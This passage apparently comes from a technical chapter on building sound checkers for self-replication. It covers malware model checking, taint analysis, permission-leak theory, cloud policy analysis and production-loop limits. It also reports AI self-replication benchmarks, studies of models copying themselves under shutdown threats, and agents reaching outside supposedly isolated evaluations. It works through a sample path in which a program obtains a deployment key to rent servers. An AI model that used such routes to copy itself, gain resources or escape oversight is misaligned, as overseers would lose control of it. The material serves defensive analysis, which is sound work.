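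In 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported working bacteriophage genomes generated by AI models. A search for ribosomes in such a genome would find none, but whether the phage can replicate depends on its surroundings, as with a strand of DNA. The checker therefore has to flag the phage unless it can rule out a host.

Jacob and colleagues' algorithm for detecting replication takes both a program and a system as input, so it can also test the system. An engineer can test the same known virus in different systems, which Jacob and colleagues call testing resilience. Engineers at the factory site could do this before installing a new repair service, to find out whether the service would supply a part of the copying machinery that known replicators lack.

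### A rule for programs that copy themselves

Kinder, Katzenbeisser and colleagues, in *Detecting Malicious Code by Model Checking*, cite tests where adding one do-nothing instruction could defeat commercial signature-based scanners. They proposed searching for the act of copying instead. Their later paper, *Proactive Detection of Computer Worms Using Model Checking*, describes the full tool, Mocca.

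Model checking tests whether a system, represented as a graph of states, satisfies a logical formula. Mocca gets its graph from a Windows program.

1. An unpacking tool restores the original code, since most worms arrive compressed.
2. A disassembler translates the machine code into readable instructions and divides them into procedures.
3. Mocca makes each instruction a node in a control-flow graph, which shows the orders in which instructions can run. Each procedure gets its own graph.
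4. Most instructions get an arrow to the next one. An unconditional jump gets an arrow to its target instead, and a conditional jump gets both arrows, so the graph covers both outcomes.
5. A call to another procedure gets an arrow to the instruction after the call. Mocca doesn't follow the call.

The self-copy rule concerns two Windows functions. GetModuleFileName stores a program's file name at a chosen memory address, and if its first input is zero, the name is that of the program making the call. CopyFile copies the file whose name is at a given address. Leaving out the details of how programs pass inputs to functions, the rule is:

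∃m EF(GetModuleFileName(0, m) ∧ EF CopyFile(m))

EF means "on some path, now or later", so the formula is true if, for some address m, the program can store its own file name at m and later copy the file named there. The full version takes 23 lines, mostly to check that the right inputs reach each function and that nothing overwrites them on the way.

Mocca evaluates the formula from the inside out. Suppose node 12 of a procedure stores the procedure's own file name at address 500, node 20 copies the file named at address 500, and node 31 copies the file named at address 700. Mocca first marks nodes 20 and 31, each with the address it uses. It then works backwards along the arrows, marking every node that can lead to one of them. Node 12 can lead to node 20 and uses the same address, so the procedure matches. Without node 20, the procedure wouldn't match even if node 12 led to node 31, because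 their addresses differ.

### What Mocca found

Kinder and colleagues tested 21 worm variants from eight families and 13 benign programs, eight of them installers. They also tried a second rule, which matches programs that open a file and later run it. Programs that plant a Trojan horse typically do this, though some legitimate programming tools do too.

| Programs | Number tested | Matched the self-copy rule | Matched either rule |
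|---|---|---|---|
| Badtrans | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bugbear | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Dumaru | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Klez | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| MyDoom | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| NetSky | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Nimda | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Swen | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **All worms** | **21** | **17** | **20** |
| **Benign programs** | **13** | **0** | **0** |

The researchers based the self-copy rule on a single worm, Klez.h, yet it matched 13 variants from five other families. That is a good result for a virus scanner, which has to detect new versions without flagging ordinary software. But the benign sample was small. A rule that flagged one in ten ordinary programs would still have about a one-in-four chance of flagging none in a sample of 13.

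For a replication checker, the relevant figure is 17, because the second rule doesn't describe copying. All 21 programs are worms, so the self-copy rule missed four replicators. Two of the four were Nimda variants, which Mocca probably missed because none of their procedures contained the calls it was searching for. It skips any procedure that lacks those calls, and a running time below 50 milliseconds generally means that it skipped them all. The self-copy check took 31 milliseconds on each Nimda variant, the same as on Notepad.

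### Why a failed match can't clear a program

Mocca's rule describes one known way of copying and meets neither premise of a sound check. A program can read its own file and write the contents elsewhere without calling CopyFile, and a quine doesn't need to read its file at all.

The detector can also miss this particular way of copying. If one procedure gets the file name and another copies the file, neither procedure's graph contains the whole pattern. When a program calculates a jump's destination as it runs, Mocca links the jump only to itself, so the graph stops there even if the copying comes next.

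Kinder and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They say that they extract the graph purely syntactically, meaning that they use the written form of the instructions without tracking the data they handle, and they call the results unsound. They mention false positives, which occur because Mocca doesn't recognise every instruction that can overwrite a value. The split procedures and calculated jumps are worse for a replication checker because they produce false negatives. The paper recommends a warning for any code the disassembler can't read.

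### Tracking values and procedure calls

Song and Touili removed some of these weaknesses in *Efficient Malware Detection Using Model-Checking*. They model a program as a pushdown system, which is a graph with a stack. Before calling a function, a program puts the function's inputs and the return address on the stack. The model can therefore follow a call into another function and back, so splitting the two steps between functions no longer hides them.

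The rule also refers to values instead of particular instructions. Suppose a worm needs to pass zero to GetModuleFileName. It could put 2 in a register (a small store inside the processor) and subtract 1 twice. A rule that tracks the register's value would catch this, but a rule that searches for an instruction setting the register to zero would miss it.

The tool detected all 200 malware samples and cleared seven of eight benign Windows programs. It flagged the eighth, java.exe, because its analysis over-approximated the possible values. It also caught 200 new variants that the researchers made with two virus generators, while the antivirus program Avira caught none. In a larger test, *PoMMaDe* (Song and Touili, 2013) reported detecting more than 600 real malware samples, with three false positives among 400 benign programs. These tools also used rules for other behaviour, such as stealing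 data, so the figures aren't detection rates for self-copying alone.

An analysis that tracks values can't always determine them exactly. Song and Touili (2013), in *Pushdown model checking for malware detection*, compare a harmless program that passes 1 to a function with malware that passes 0. If the analysis can't tell which value a register holds, an over-approximation may flag both programs and an under-approximation may clear both. They sometimes prefer to track register names, which would separate these two programs. Because names can also mislead a replication checker, it should accept the extra flag from over-approximation.

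The rule must also handle uncertain values correctly. In the model from *Efficient Malware Detection Using Model-Checking*, the stack holds sets of possible values, and the self-copy formula requires the set {0}. Read literally, the formula doesn't match {0, 1}, although the real value might be 0. A sound rule would match any set that contains 0.

On its *PoMMaDe* page, IRIF, the Paris computer science institute that hosts the tool, explains the answer "No" as meaning that the program is benign. That answer establishes only that the program matched none of the supplied rules, in a model that assumes programs change the stack only through the usual instructions. Some malware also rewrites its own instructions while running, and *Analyzing a Concurrent Self-Modifying Program*, by Messahel and Touili, extends the approach to programs that do this in several parallel threads. Better models help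 with the assumptions about how programs run, but a list of known behaviours still can't rule out harmful behaviours that aren't on it.

### Following the design's own code

A sound version follows the design's own code or structure wherever it could go, and flags the design if any of it could reach something that may later run or operate. It doesn't need a list of copying methods, but it does need a complete list of the ways in which things at the site can start working. Security researchers call this kind of tracking taint analysis. The checker puts a mark on the design's own code and spreads the mark by these rules:

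- Everything written in the program starts with the mark, including stored text and numbers. This covers quines.
- Data from outside also gets the mark, unless the environment model shows that it can't contain the design.
- Anything calculated from marked data gets the mark, so compression and encryption don't remove it.
- Anything written as a result of a test on marked data gets the mark.
- Anything that a service makes from marked data gets the mark.

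The fourth rule is easy to leave out. Suppose a program reads each bit of its own file. If the bit is 1, it copies a bit from a file containing only 1s, and otherwise it copies one from a file containing only 0s. The new file is identical to the program's own file, even though none of its bits were copied from that file.

Here is how the mark spreads from an installer that puts the pump driver on new controllers.

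| Step | What happens | Where the mark has spread |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The installer reads its own package, which contains the installer and the pump driver | Memory |
| 2 | It encrypts the package | The encrypted data |
| 3 | It sends the data to a second controller | The second controller's inbox |
| 4 | A service there decrypts the package and saves whatever the job list names | The program folder |
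| 5 | At the next restart, the second controller runs everything in that folder | A running program |

The checker flags the installer at step 5. The installer never spreads if the job list names only the pump driver, but if the list names the whole package, the second controller gets a working installer that can send the package to a third. Mocca might find nothing suspicious here, because the installer can send the package without using either of the Windows functions in the self-copy rule.

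This version would probably also flag the eight installers that Mocca cleared, since installers put runnable files on a computer, often from their own packages. A backup tool that saves the whole disk saves itself too, and restoring the disk elsewhere produces a second working backup tool. A compiler given its own source code can produce another compiler.

Some of these programs can pass after a redesign. The engineers could keep the pump driver in a separate file that no program can change, and have the installer copy only that file, unaltered. The mark would then never reach the program folder, provided the driver had passed its own check. The backup tool could pass if nothing can run the stored copies and a person must approve each restoration. Compilers are harder to clear because their output is meant to run. The site could hold new programs in a folder from which nothing can start them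 until an engineer approves each one.

Physical designs need the same tracking. If an arm presses the module's bracket into sand, the mark passes to the mould, then to the casting, and then to any machine that includes the casting. A module might also order "item 7" from a workshop that already has the module's drawings. The order contains almost no information, but it needs a mark too because it leads to a second module.

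A checker that tracks only information would miss the frog-cell clusters of Kriegman and colleagues, which do not pass a plan to their offspring. For physical designs, the mark therefore also has to spread to anything the design moves or assembles, and the checker has to flag the design if the result might be another working copy.

### Packages and agent extensions

Software registries supply a lot of copying machinery. npm, the main registry for JavaScript, stores packages and sends them to anyone who requests them. When someone installs a package, npm can run scripts that the package lists. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a report by the security company Datadog on Shai-Hulud 2.0, a self-replicating npm worm identified in November 2025. The worm compromised 796 packages with a combined total of more than 20 million weekly downloads,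 and it needed no central server to direct it.

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*, tested 11 tools on 6,420 malicious and 7,288 benign package versions. The best conventional tool, GuardDog, uses taint analysis and had an F1 score of 93.32%. F1 combines the share of malware a tool catches with the share of its flags that are correct. The researchers attribute many errors to the gap between what code can do and what its author intends, since the same function call can run a build script or give an attacker control. They also found that tools that analyse only code could not detect 21% of the malware, because the attack was elsewhere in the package. A replication checker can ignore intentions, which makes its job simpler but produces more flags. It still has to check every part of the package that npm might run.

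Agent skills are packages of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an AI agent loads to learn a procedure. *SkillsMetric* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) scored skills partly by tracking data from a sensitive source to a network connection. Its tool caught 93% of the samples that stole data but none of the 11 that destroyed files, because those used the same commands as an ordinary clean-up script. None of the paper's 16 attack types is specifically self-copying. The closest is resource abuse, which includes fork bombs (programs that keep starting copies of themselves). The tool caught four of the six resource-abuse samples.

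Chen and colleagues set the threshold to suit ordinary skills, and it flagged only 1.75% of about 138,000 real skills. The highest-scoring skills were mostly legitimate security tools. Designers of a sound checker can't choose its flag rate this way, because a weak sign of copying may be the only one.

Other scanners for agent skills also miss malicious code and flag harmless code. *AgentTrap* (2026) reports that the best outside scanner flagged only 50 of 91 malicious tasks. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) describes a scanner that wrongly flagged `re.compile()`, a Python function that prepares a text search, as an attempt to inject code. The system in *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) treats a match as evidence for further analysis, not as a verdict. That is sensible for finding malware, but a replication checker also must not count the absence of a match as evidence that a skill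 is safe.

AI agents also add plain text to the list of things that can run, because an agent may read a text file and act on it. A sentence that tells agents to pass it on could therefore replicate without containing any code. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) argues that a file becomes dangerous when outside content gets into it and an agent later reads it while still able to take high-risk actions, and that being readable or writable isn't enough by itself. In the data-flow test, such a file counts as a place where marked text can start to operate. A checker could clear an agent that keeps notes if the agent loses its ability to write files, send messages or use other tools before it reads the notes, and doesn't regain that ability while anything from the notes can still affect its decisions.

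## Tracing how a design could obtain resources

A design that can reach its own description and some copying machinery still needs material for the copy or somewhere to run it. The resource test lists the matter, energy, computing power, money and permissions that the design could get without a new grant from a human. If every copy needs something that the design can neither obtain nor make, the checker can clear the design. The production-loop test checks whether the design could make the missing item, using this list as its freely available inputs.

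### What counts as a fresh grant

A fresh grant is a person's decision to release a particular amount of a resource for a particular purpose, such as signing for one controller. If someone switched on automatic reordering two years ago, that was a standing grant, and the controllers that arrive today count as freely available.

Suppose the parts for a factory module cost $10,000. A one-time budget of $50,000 pays for at most five modules. A budget of $10,000 a month pays for another module every month, so the number of modules grows slowly but without limit. Rented servers, however, must be paid for again every month. If a server costs $100 a month, the same monthly budget supports at most 100 servers at once. That limit disappears if each copy can open its own account with its own allowance.

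The test also has to follow exchanges. A module with no budget could still make steel pump housings. If the income from selling them goes into the account used to buy parts, the module has in effect traded steel for controllers. Engineers who list materials and finances separately could easily miss this.

### Why the spread of permissions is undecidable

A program obtains most of its resources through permissions. It gets a server, for example, because an account lets it start one. Tracing these permissions is difficult because programs can pass them to each other, so a program may end up with different permissions from those it started with.

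Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, described permissions with a table called an access matrix. It has a row for each subject, meaning anything that can act, and a column for each object, such as a file. (Subjects also have columns, because one subject can have rights over another.) In one of their examples, Sam creates two files, then lets Joe run one and read the other:

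| | Code | Data |
|---|---|---|
| **Sam** | own | own |
| **Joe** | execute | read |

Each command checks the table for certain rights and changes the table if they are present. It can add or delete rights, or create or destroy subjects and objects. For example, one command lets the owner of a file give anyone the right to read it. Joe doesn't own Data, so he can't use this command to share it.

A right leaks if some sequence of commands can put it in a cell that didn't contain it. For a replication checker, the right might be "start a server" and the row might belong to the candidate design. Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can always tell whether a right will leak. Their proof builds a Turing machine out of permissions:

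1. Each cell of the tape is a subject, and each subject owns the next one along.
2. The symbol in a cell is a right that its subject has over itself.
3. The machine's current state is another right of this kind, which only the subject for the current cell has.
4. Each rule of the machine becomes a command. Take the rule "in state q, on reading X, write Y, move left and enter state p". The command deletes q and X from the current subject, gives it Y, and gives p to the subject on its left.
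5. When the machine moves past the end of the tape it has used so far, the command creates a new subject.

The right that stands for the machine's final state leaks only if the machine reaches that state, and no algorithm can decide for every machine whether it will. The subjects don't run any programs in this proof, so the permission rules alone are enough to make it undecidable whether a right leaks.

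Restricting the commands helps only a little. If each command performs only one operation, an algorithm can answer the question, but then a command can't even create a file and record its owner, which takes two operations. If commands can't create anything, the table has a fixed size and the question is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable with a moderate amount of memory. The hardest cases probably take exponential time.

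Harrison and colleagues hoped for a resource test like the LR(k) test for programming languages. A language's grammar is ambiguous if some text has two possible readings, and no algorithm can determine for every grammar whether it is ambiguous. Any grammar that passes the LR(k) test is unambiguous, but one that fails may be unambiguous too. Most programming languages have grammars that pass, so the lack of an exact test causes little trouble. A resource test should work the same way, with permission rules simple enough that most harmless designs pass.

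They also recommend deleting trusted subjects from the table before looking for leaks. Otherwise a leak is nearly always possible, because an owner can give the right away. For the resource test, engineers should delete the people whose approval counts as a fresh grant, but keep any script that approves requests automatically and any person who approves every request.

### The take-grant model

Fixing the commands in advance also makes the question decidable. *Foundational Results*, a chapter of a computer security textbook, reports that Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented such a system in 1976. Their question can be answered in time proportional to the size of the system.

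Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, draws the system as a graph. The nodes are subjects and objects, and an arrow from x to y carries the rights that x has over y. Only subjects can act, and there are four rules:

- **Take:** if x has the "take" right over y, x can copy any right that y has.
- **Grant:** if x has the "grant" right over y, x can give y any right that x has.
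- **Create:** x can create a new node and have any rights over it.
- **Remove:** x can give up its rights over another node.

It seems natural to follow only the arrows that let a program take rights, but this misses some paths. In Snyder's example, a can grant rights to c but can't take any from it, and c has a right over b that a wants. The right can still reach a:

1. a creates a new object, d, with take and grant rights over it.
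2. a gives c the right to grant to d.
3. c gives d its right over b.
4. a takes that right from d.

The right has moved backwards along the arrow from a to c. When all the nodes are subjects and they cooperate, a node p can get a right over q if some node already has that right and a chain of take or grant arrows, each pointing either way, connects that node to p. A computer can test this by visiting each arrow once.

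If the chain passes through objects such as files, which can't act, some connections don't work. Snyder gives the exact conditions, but a checker can treat every object as a subject. This only adds possible behaviour, so the check stays sound.

In step 3, c has to cooperate. Snyder calls the number of subjects that must act the "conspiracy" and shows how to find the smallest one. A checker shouldn't clear a design on the grounds that a large conspiracy is unlikely, because services routinely follow instructions in their inputs. Snyder also analyses theft, in which no owner of a right grants it to anyone, and points out that an owner might still be tricked into helping in some other way.

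The take-grant test is fast because its model leaves out conditions. A subject that can grant a node one of its rights can grant it all of them, so the model can't represent a rule such as "share the key only with programs that an engineer has approved". On a site where most services share a network, almost every program may be connected to almost every right. The test is therefore a good first pass, but the designs it flags need to be checked again using a model with more detailed rules.

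### A program that reaches a second server

Suppose a designer submits a forecaster, a program that predicts how much steel the site will need. It can read a shared folder and edit the backup service's settings to include its reports in the backups. It can't start programs on its own computer or write to any folder from which programs run.

The checker treats each right as a node in a graph and applies these rules:

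- Anyone who can edit the backup settings can make the service copy any file it can read into the shared folder.
- Anyone who can do that and read the shared folder can read the deployment key, a password for renting servers.
- Anyone with the key can rent a server and charge it to the site.
- Anyone who can rent a server and supply a program can run that program on the server.

It adds every right that the rules allow, then repeats until nothing changes.

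| Round | Rights added |
|---|---|
| Start | Edit the backup settings; read the shared folder; supply its own program text |
| 1 | Have the backup service copy files into the shared folder |
| 2 | Read the deployment key |
| 3 | Rent a server |
| 4 | Run a second forecaster on that server |
| 5 | None |

The first forecaster can give the second one the key, so the second can rent a server too. The checker therefore flags the design. None of the forecaster's own permissions looks dangerous. The danger comes from the backup service, which can read a key that the forecaster can't. With 500 possible rights, the calculation stops after at most 501 rounds.

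### Ignoring revocation, timing and numbers

Like the updater's table, this one never loses a right. The checker therefore ignores precautions such as changing the deployment key every night or stopping the backup service from reading keys during working hours. This gives a false positive if the backup service can only read expired keys.

Ignoring revocation is sound only under some definitions of a leak. Harrison and colleagues, in their proof for commands with a single operation, wrongly argued that deletions couldn't matter because commands only test whether rights are present. Tripunitara and Li give a counterexample in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*. Suppose a subject has a right, loses it and then gets it back. Under the 1976 definition, the right leaks when it returns, because the cell was empty just before. Without the deletion, there is no leak. The theorem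 still holds, and Tripunitara and Li supply a corrected proof.

Tripunitara and Li prefer to define a system as unsafe only if a right can appear where it was absent at the start. A replication checker should use a broader definition and count any right that the design ever has, including those it starts with. It should also count a right that one command adds and then deletes, because a program needs only a moment to copy a key. Harrison and colleagues counted such momentary rights, but Tripunitara and Li's preferred definition leaves them out.

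With this broader definition, ignoring deletions can't make the checker miss a path, as long as no rule requires something to be absent. "Rent a server if there isn't one already" is a rule that does, so the checker should drop its condition, as it does for Petri nets.

Harrison and Ruzzo showed in 1978 that the general question is undecidable even without deletions, because commands can keep creating subjects. The forecaster's graph avoids this by using a single node for all rented servers. If one server has a right, the checker treats them all as having it, which may add false positives but keeps the graph finite.

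The graph also needs nodes for things that don't exist yet. Tripunitara and Li give the example of a configuration file that a program creates if it can't find one. Similarly, if the forecaster could create a settings file for another service, that file belongs in the graph.

### Which right to remove

To find a repair, the checker can delete one right at a time and run the calculation again.

| Change | Result |
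|---|---|
| The backup service can no longer read the deployment key | Stops after round 1; the forecaster still does its job |
| A person must approve each server rental | Stops after round 2; other users of the key have to wait for approval |
| The forecaster can no longer edit the backup settings | Stops at the start; nobody backs up its new reports |
| The forecaster can't read its own program file | No effect, because a program can carry its own text |

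The first change is the best one here, since the backup service doesn't need to save that key. But if an old log file in the shared folder also contains the key, the forecaster can reach it by a second path, and the first change is no longer enough. Running the calculation again would reveal this, as long as the graph includes the log file. Requiring approval for each rental blocks both paths.

### Tools that trace permissions

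Engineers already use software that does parts of this job. Google's *capslock* (2025) describes a tool that reports what packages in the Go programming language can do, such as read files or use the network. The tool follows chains of function calls until they reach privileged operations in Go's standard library.

Capslock usefully over-approximates what code can do. According to Google's *Caveats*, it assumes that every block of code might run. If a function reads a file only when a certain setting is true, Capslock reports that the function can read files, even if the setting is always false. It also reports some operations it can't inspect, such as calls to other programs and code written in C, and has a separate category for call paths it couldn't analyse properly. A replication checker should assume that any of these could do anything.

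Capslock doesn't guarantee that a package lacks a capability. In Go, two threads that change the same variable at the same time can cause arbitrary behaviour, and Capslock doesn't warn about this. Its results also apply to only one build, so they may omit functions that exist only on another operating system. The label "can use the network" covers both a driver that contacts one pump and a program that rents servers. Capslock's report is therefore a good starting point for a graph of rights, but engineers have to add the network destinations.

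*Bringing Capslock analysis to deps.dev*, by McClintock and Dethridge, gives figures that suggest how many flags to expect. Fewer than 2% of package updates need a new capability, so most updates would add nothing to the starting rights. But 9% of Go packages depend, directly or indirectly, on a package that uses Go's library for running other programs. A checker that assumed the worst about those programs would flag all of these packages.

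For cloud services, the permissions are in policies, which list the requests that a provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) should allow or deny. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues) presents Zelkova, which translates a policy into a logical formula and passes it to an automatic solver. The solver covers every possible request at once. If it proves that no request from outside the company satisfies the formula, the policy allows no such request.

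A checker needs to consider policies together. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a role called Ace, in account 111, tries to read photos that belong to account 222. The policy on the photos allows account 111 but doesn't mention Ace, while Ace's policy allows it to read the photos. AWS allows the request because account 111 can pass its access on to Ace. A checker that required both policies to allow Ace by name would wrongly report that Ace has no access. A replication checker with this flaw could miss a real path to a server.

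Barnett and colleagues' tool handles this by evaluating the policy on the photos twice, once for Ace and once for account 111. They compared their model with the real authorisation software on about 1,500 combinations of policies, and the two agreed every time. The tests also exposed two cases that the official documentation didn't cover. Zelkova was fast enough even though the problem it solves is PSPACE-complete, with a median response time of 182 milliseconds in a sample of a million requests.

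The solver's conclusions are sound for the model, but the evidence that the model matches the real software comes from tests. The analysis also assumes that the policies don't change. A program that can edit a policy may be able to give itself new access, so the checker needs a rule for policy changes and has to repeat the analysis after each one.

AWS's IAM Access Analyzer also uses Zelkova, in this case to help customers find resources that outsiders can reach. AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work* explains that the tool reports outside access when it can't determine whether a policy allows it. However, the tool doesn't currently report access by AWS's own services, which might act on a design's behalf. It can also take up to 30 minutes to analyse a changed policy, and some changes aren't analysed until a scan that runs within 24 hours. A program could rent a server long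 before then, so a site should check a policy change before making it.

AI agents obtain resources through tools, such as a web browser or a command line. Two research systems from 2025 control these tools while the agent runs. One of them, Progent, checks each tool call against rules on which tools the agent may use and with what inputs. If every call goes through Progent, the agent can't make a call that the rules forbid. The rules may still allow too much, since permission to run any command lets the agent do anything its computer account can do.

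CaMeL derives a plan from the user's request before the agent reads anything from outside, so a web page can't add steps to the plan. It also tracks where data came from and limits where it can go. This protects against instructions hidden in a document, but not against a user who asks for copies. Both systems are useful to a replication checker mainly because they can enforce the limits assumed in the graph.

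### Testing what agents can do

A graph shows which permissions an agent could use, but an agent may not be able to use them all. RepliBench, which the UK's AI Security Institute published in 2025, measures the abilities that an AI model would need to replicate. It divides replication into four parts:

- obtaining resources, such as money and computing power
- getting a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves
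- setting up the copy on another computer
- keeping the copy running there for a long time

The benchmark has 86 tasks in 20 families. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models tested, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 families, and in nine on the hardest versions of the tasks. The models could rent servers from cloud providers and write programs that spread themselves, but they had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would keep running reliably.

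The Institute concluded that these models didn't pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving quickly. Much stronger models have appeared since, so a checker shouldn't treat an identity check as a barrier just because Claude 3.7 Sonnet struggled with it.

Success on separate tasks doesn't show that a model can complete the whole sequence. If a model succeeds at each of the four parts 80% of the time, and the results are independent, it completes all four in about 41% of attempts. A low success rate per attempt is less reassuring than it looks, because an agent may be able to try again.

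In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) study the whole act of replication, in which a model puts a working replica on another machine without human supervision. Their February 2026 version adds a scenario with limited resources and persistent shutdown threats. The aim is partly to learn whether models copy themselves to survive, while RepliBench measures whether they can carry out the necessary steps. The report as a whole covers 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

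In a resource test, an agent's motives matter less than the routes it finds. A behavioural test can discover a route missing from the graph, such as a password in an old log file or a bug in a service. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that agents in supposedly isolated evaluations had reached outside systems, so an agent can sometimes reach more than its declared permissions indicate.

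A behavioural test covers only what the agent tried, and an agent that fails to rent a server today might succeed after an upgrade to a better model. A graph includes every order in which an agent could use the listed rights, even orders that no current model would try. Engineers should use behavioural tests to add routes to the graph, but never remove a route because an agent failed to use it.

### Cartridges and ambient material

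For a physical machine, the relevant permissions include access to doors and sockets, and to whatever its arms can reach. Some machines get an essential material only from sealed cartridges that people supply. Others use ambient resources, such as sunlight, soil or scrap. NASA's proposed lunar factory would do this by processing lunar soil.

Suppose each factory module contains 500 grams of an alloy that nothing on the site can make, and the alloy arrives in two-kilogram cartridges. One cartridge is enough for four modules. If every working copy needs the alloy and a person hands over each cartridge, the number of modules can't keep growing unless someone hands over more cartridges.

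This limit can fail in several ways. A module might build a smaller version of itself that needs only five grams of alloy, so that one cartridge is enough for 400 copies. The engineers therefore have to base the limit on the least alloy that any working copy could need, which may be much less than the original contains. The module could also take alloy from other machines. If the site receives ten new pumps a week and each contains some of the alloy, the module has a regular supply even if nobody gives it another cartridge. Automatic cartridge deliveries would also give it a regular supply.

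In 2015, groups led by George Church and Farren Isaacs reported *E. coli* engineered with a similar limit: the bacteria need an artificial amino acid to survive. Bacteria that depend on an ordinary nutrient may find it in soil or get it from other microbes, but the artificial amino acid isn't found in nature. The checker still has to account for mutations that remove the need for it, and for any tank that is constantly supplied with it.

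For the factory module, the finished list might look like this:

| Input | Freely available? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Steel | Yes | Deliveries arrive automatically |
| Electricity | Yes | A new module can plug into the site's supply |
| Scrap metal | Yes | The arms can reach the scrap bin |
| Controllers | Yes | The purchasing software reorders them |
| Special alloy | No | A person hands over each cartridge, and nothing else on the site contains it |

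If a person had to approve each controller, that entry would change to "no". The module could then replicate only if the machines on the site could make a controller from the other available inputs, or build a module that works without one.

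## Testing whether production loops close

If a person has to approve each controller, the factory module can multiply only if the machines on the site can make controllers themselves. Controllers need chips, and making chips takes more machines and materials, some of which the site would also have to make. To find out whether production closes, the checker needs the resource test's list of free inputs and a list of every process the design and its surroundings can carry out.

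The checker has to add up the effects of all the processes together rather than follow one requirement at a time, because processes can depend on each other in circles and the quantities matter. For example, a workshop that wears out two drill bits to make one can make drill bits, but it will soon run out of them.

### Weights that limit the number of robots

Suppose a robot has unlimited feedstock. It can make parts, and it can assemble four parts and a chip into another robot. The table shows the net change from running each process once. Feedstock has no row because it never runs out.

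| | Make a part | Assemble a robot |
|---|---|---|
| **Parts (P)** | +1 | −4 |
| **Chips (C)** | 0 | −1 |
| **Robots (R)** | 0 | +1 |

We call this table the matrix S. Making a part needs a robot but doesn't use it up, so the robot's net change is 0.

We can give each item a weight of zero or more and add up the weights of everything on the site. If no process can increase this total, it can never exceed its starting value. If robots also have a positive weight, their number is limited, because each robot adds its weight to the total.

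Weights of 1 for robots, 1 for chips and 0 for parts work here. Making a part leaves the weighted total unchanged, and so does assembly, which adds one robot and removes one chip. The number of robots plus chips therefore never rises, so a site that starts with one robot and three chips can never have more than four robots, whatever the order of work and however long it runs.

In symbols, the condition is yᵀS ≤ 0, where y is the list of weights. If n₀ is the starting stock, the number of robots can never exceed (y · n₀)/y_R, where y_R is the weight of a robot. The building grants for the factory module work the same way, with a weight of 1 for each module and each unused grant.

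Finding suitable weights is a linear programming problem, which means maximising or minimising a sum subject to limits that are also sums. The checker maximises y_R, subject to yᵀS ≤ 0, no negative weights, and y_R ≤ 1. The maximum is always 0 or 1, because if any positive y_R works, we can scale up all the weights until y_R reaches 1. Computers routinely solve linear programs with thousands of items and processes, whereas an exact test of the same list as a Petri net can need an impractical amount of memory.

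If a design has several kinds of working copy, each kind needs a positive weight. For example, the module that contains 500 grams of special alloy might also be able to build a smaller version containing five grams. The site starts with one full-sized module, a two-kilogram cartridge of alloy, and unlimited supplies of everything else. If each gram of alloy in the cartridge has a weight of 1 and each module of either size has a weight of 5, the starting total is 2,005. Building a module of either size never raises this total, so there can never be more than 401 modules.

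Now suppose the small modules can take a full-sized one apart and recover its alloy. That process removes a weight of 5 and adds 500, so the proof fails. Raising the weight of a full-sized module to 500 fixes the proof. The starting total is then 2,500, and since every module weighs at least 5, the new limit is 500 modules. The modules can reach this limit by building 400 small modules from the cartridge and another 100 from the original.

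Solvers usually work with rounded decimals, so a process might appear to leave the total unchanged when it really adds a billionth. If the process repeated without end, even that increase would remove the limit. The checker should therefore convert the weights to exact fractions and recheck every column, which takes only multiplication and addition.

### When no weights exist

Suppose the robot learns to make a chip out of two parts.

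| | Make a part | Make a chip | Assemble a robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Parts (P)** | +1 | −2 | −4 |
| **Chips (C)** | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| **Robots (R)** | 0 | 0 | +1 |

The total weight of a process's outputs may not exceed the total weight of its inputs. Feedstock has weight 0, so the parts made from it must also have weight 0. Chips are made from parts, so their weight must be 0 too. A robot consists of parts and a chip, so its weight must also be 0. Since no set of weights gives robots a positive value, the checker can't clear the design.

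The solver also finds a plan for making an extra robot:

| Process | Runs | Parts | Chips | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make a part | 6 | +6 | 0 | 0 |
| Make a chip | 1 | −2 | +1 | 0 |
| Assemble a robot | 1 | −4 | −1 | +1 |
| **Total** | | **0** | **0** | **+1** |

Everything is back where it started, except that there is one more robot. The site can repeat the plan forever.

Linear programming duality guarantees that the checker gets either suitable weights or such a plan. A plan is a list v of how many times to run each process, where every row of Sv is at least 0 and the robots' row is at least 1. If S contains only whole numbers or fractions, v can too, and multiplying v by a common denominator makes every run count a whole number.

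A plan and suitable weights can't both exist. The plan would leave at least as much of everything and more robots, so it would increase any weighted total in which robots have a positive weight, but suitable weights rule out any increase.

A plan also shows that the robots can multiply without limit from some starting stock, because with enough of everything in store, the processes can run in any order. The actual site may not have that stock.

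### A loop that cannot start

Suppose making a chip also requires an etching mask, a patterned plate that the work doesn't use up. Robots can make a new mask only by copying an existing one, and the site has none, so they will never make a chip. But making a chip causes no net change in the number of masks, so the column for chip-making looks the same as before. The solver therefore finds the same plan of six parts, one chip and one assembly, and the checker flags a harmless design.

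Chemists have the same problem with catalysts, which a reaction needs but doesn't consume. *Autocatalytic Cores in Reaction Networks with Explicit Catalysis* (Golnik, Gatter and colleagues, 2026) confirms that when a substance appears on both sides of a reaction, the matrix of net changes isn't enough to determine which self-amplifying loops a network contains. Two networks can have the same matrix even when only one of them needs a particular catalyst.

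The checker can remove many of these false positives by first finding which processes could ever run. As it did with the forecaster's permissions, it builds a list, starting with the free inputs and everything on the site, then adding the products of any process whose requirements, including tools and catalysts, are already on the list.

1. The list starts with feedstock and a robot.
2. The robot can make parts, so parts join the list.
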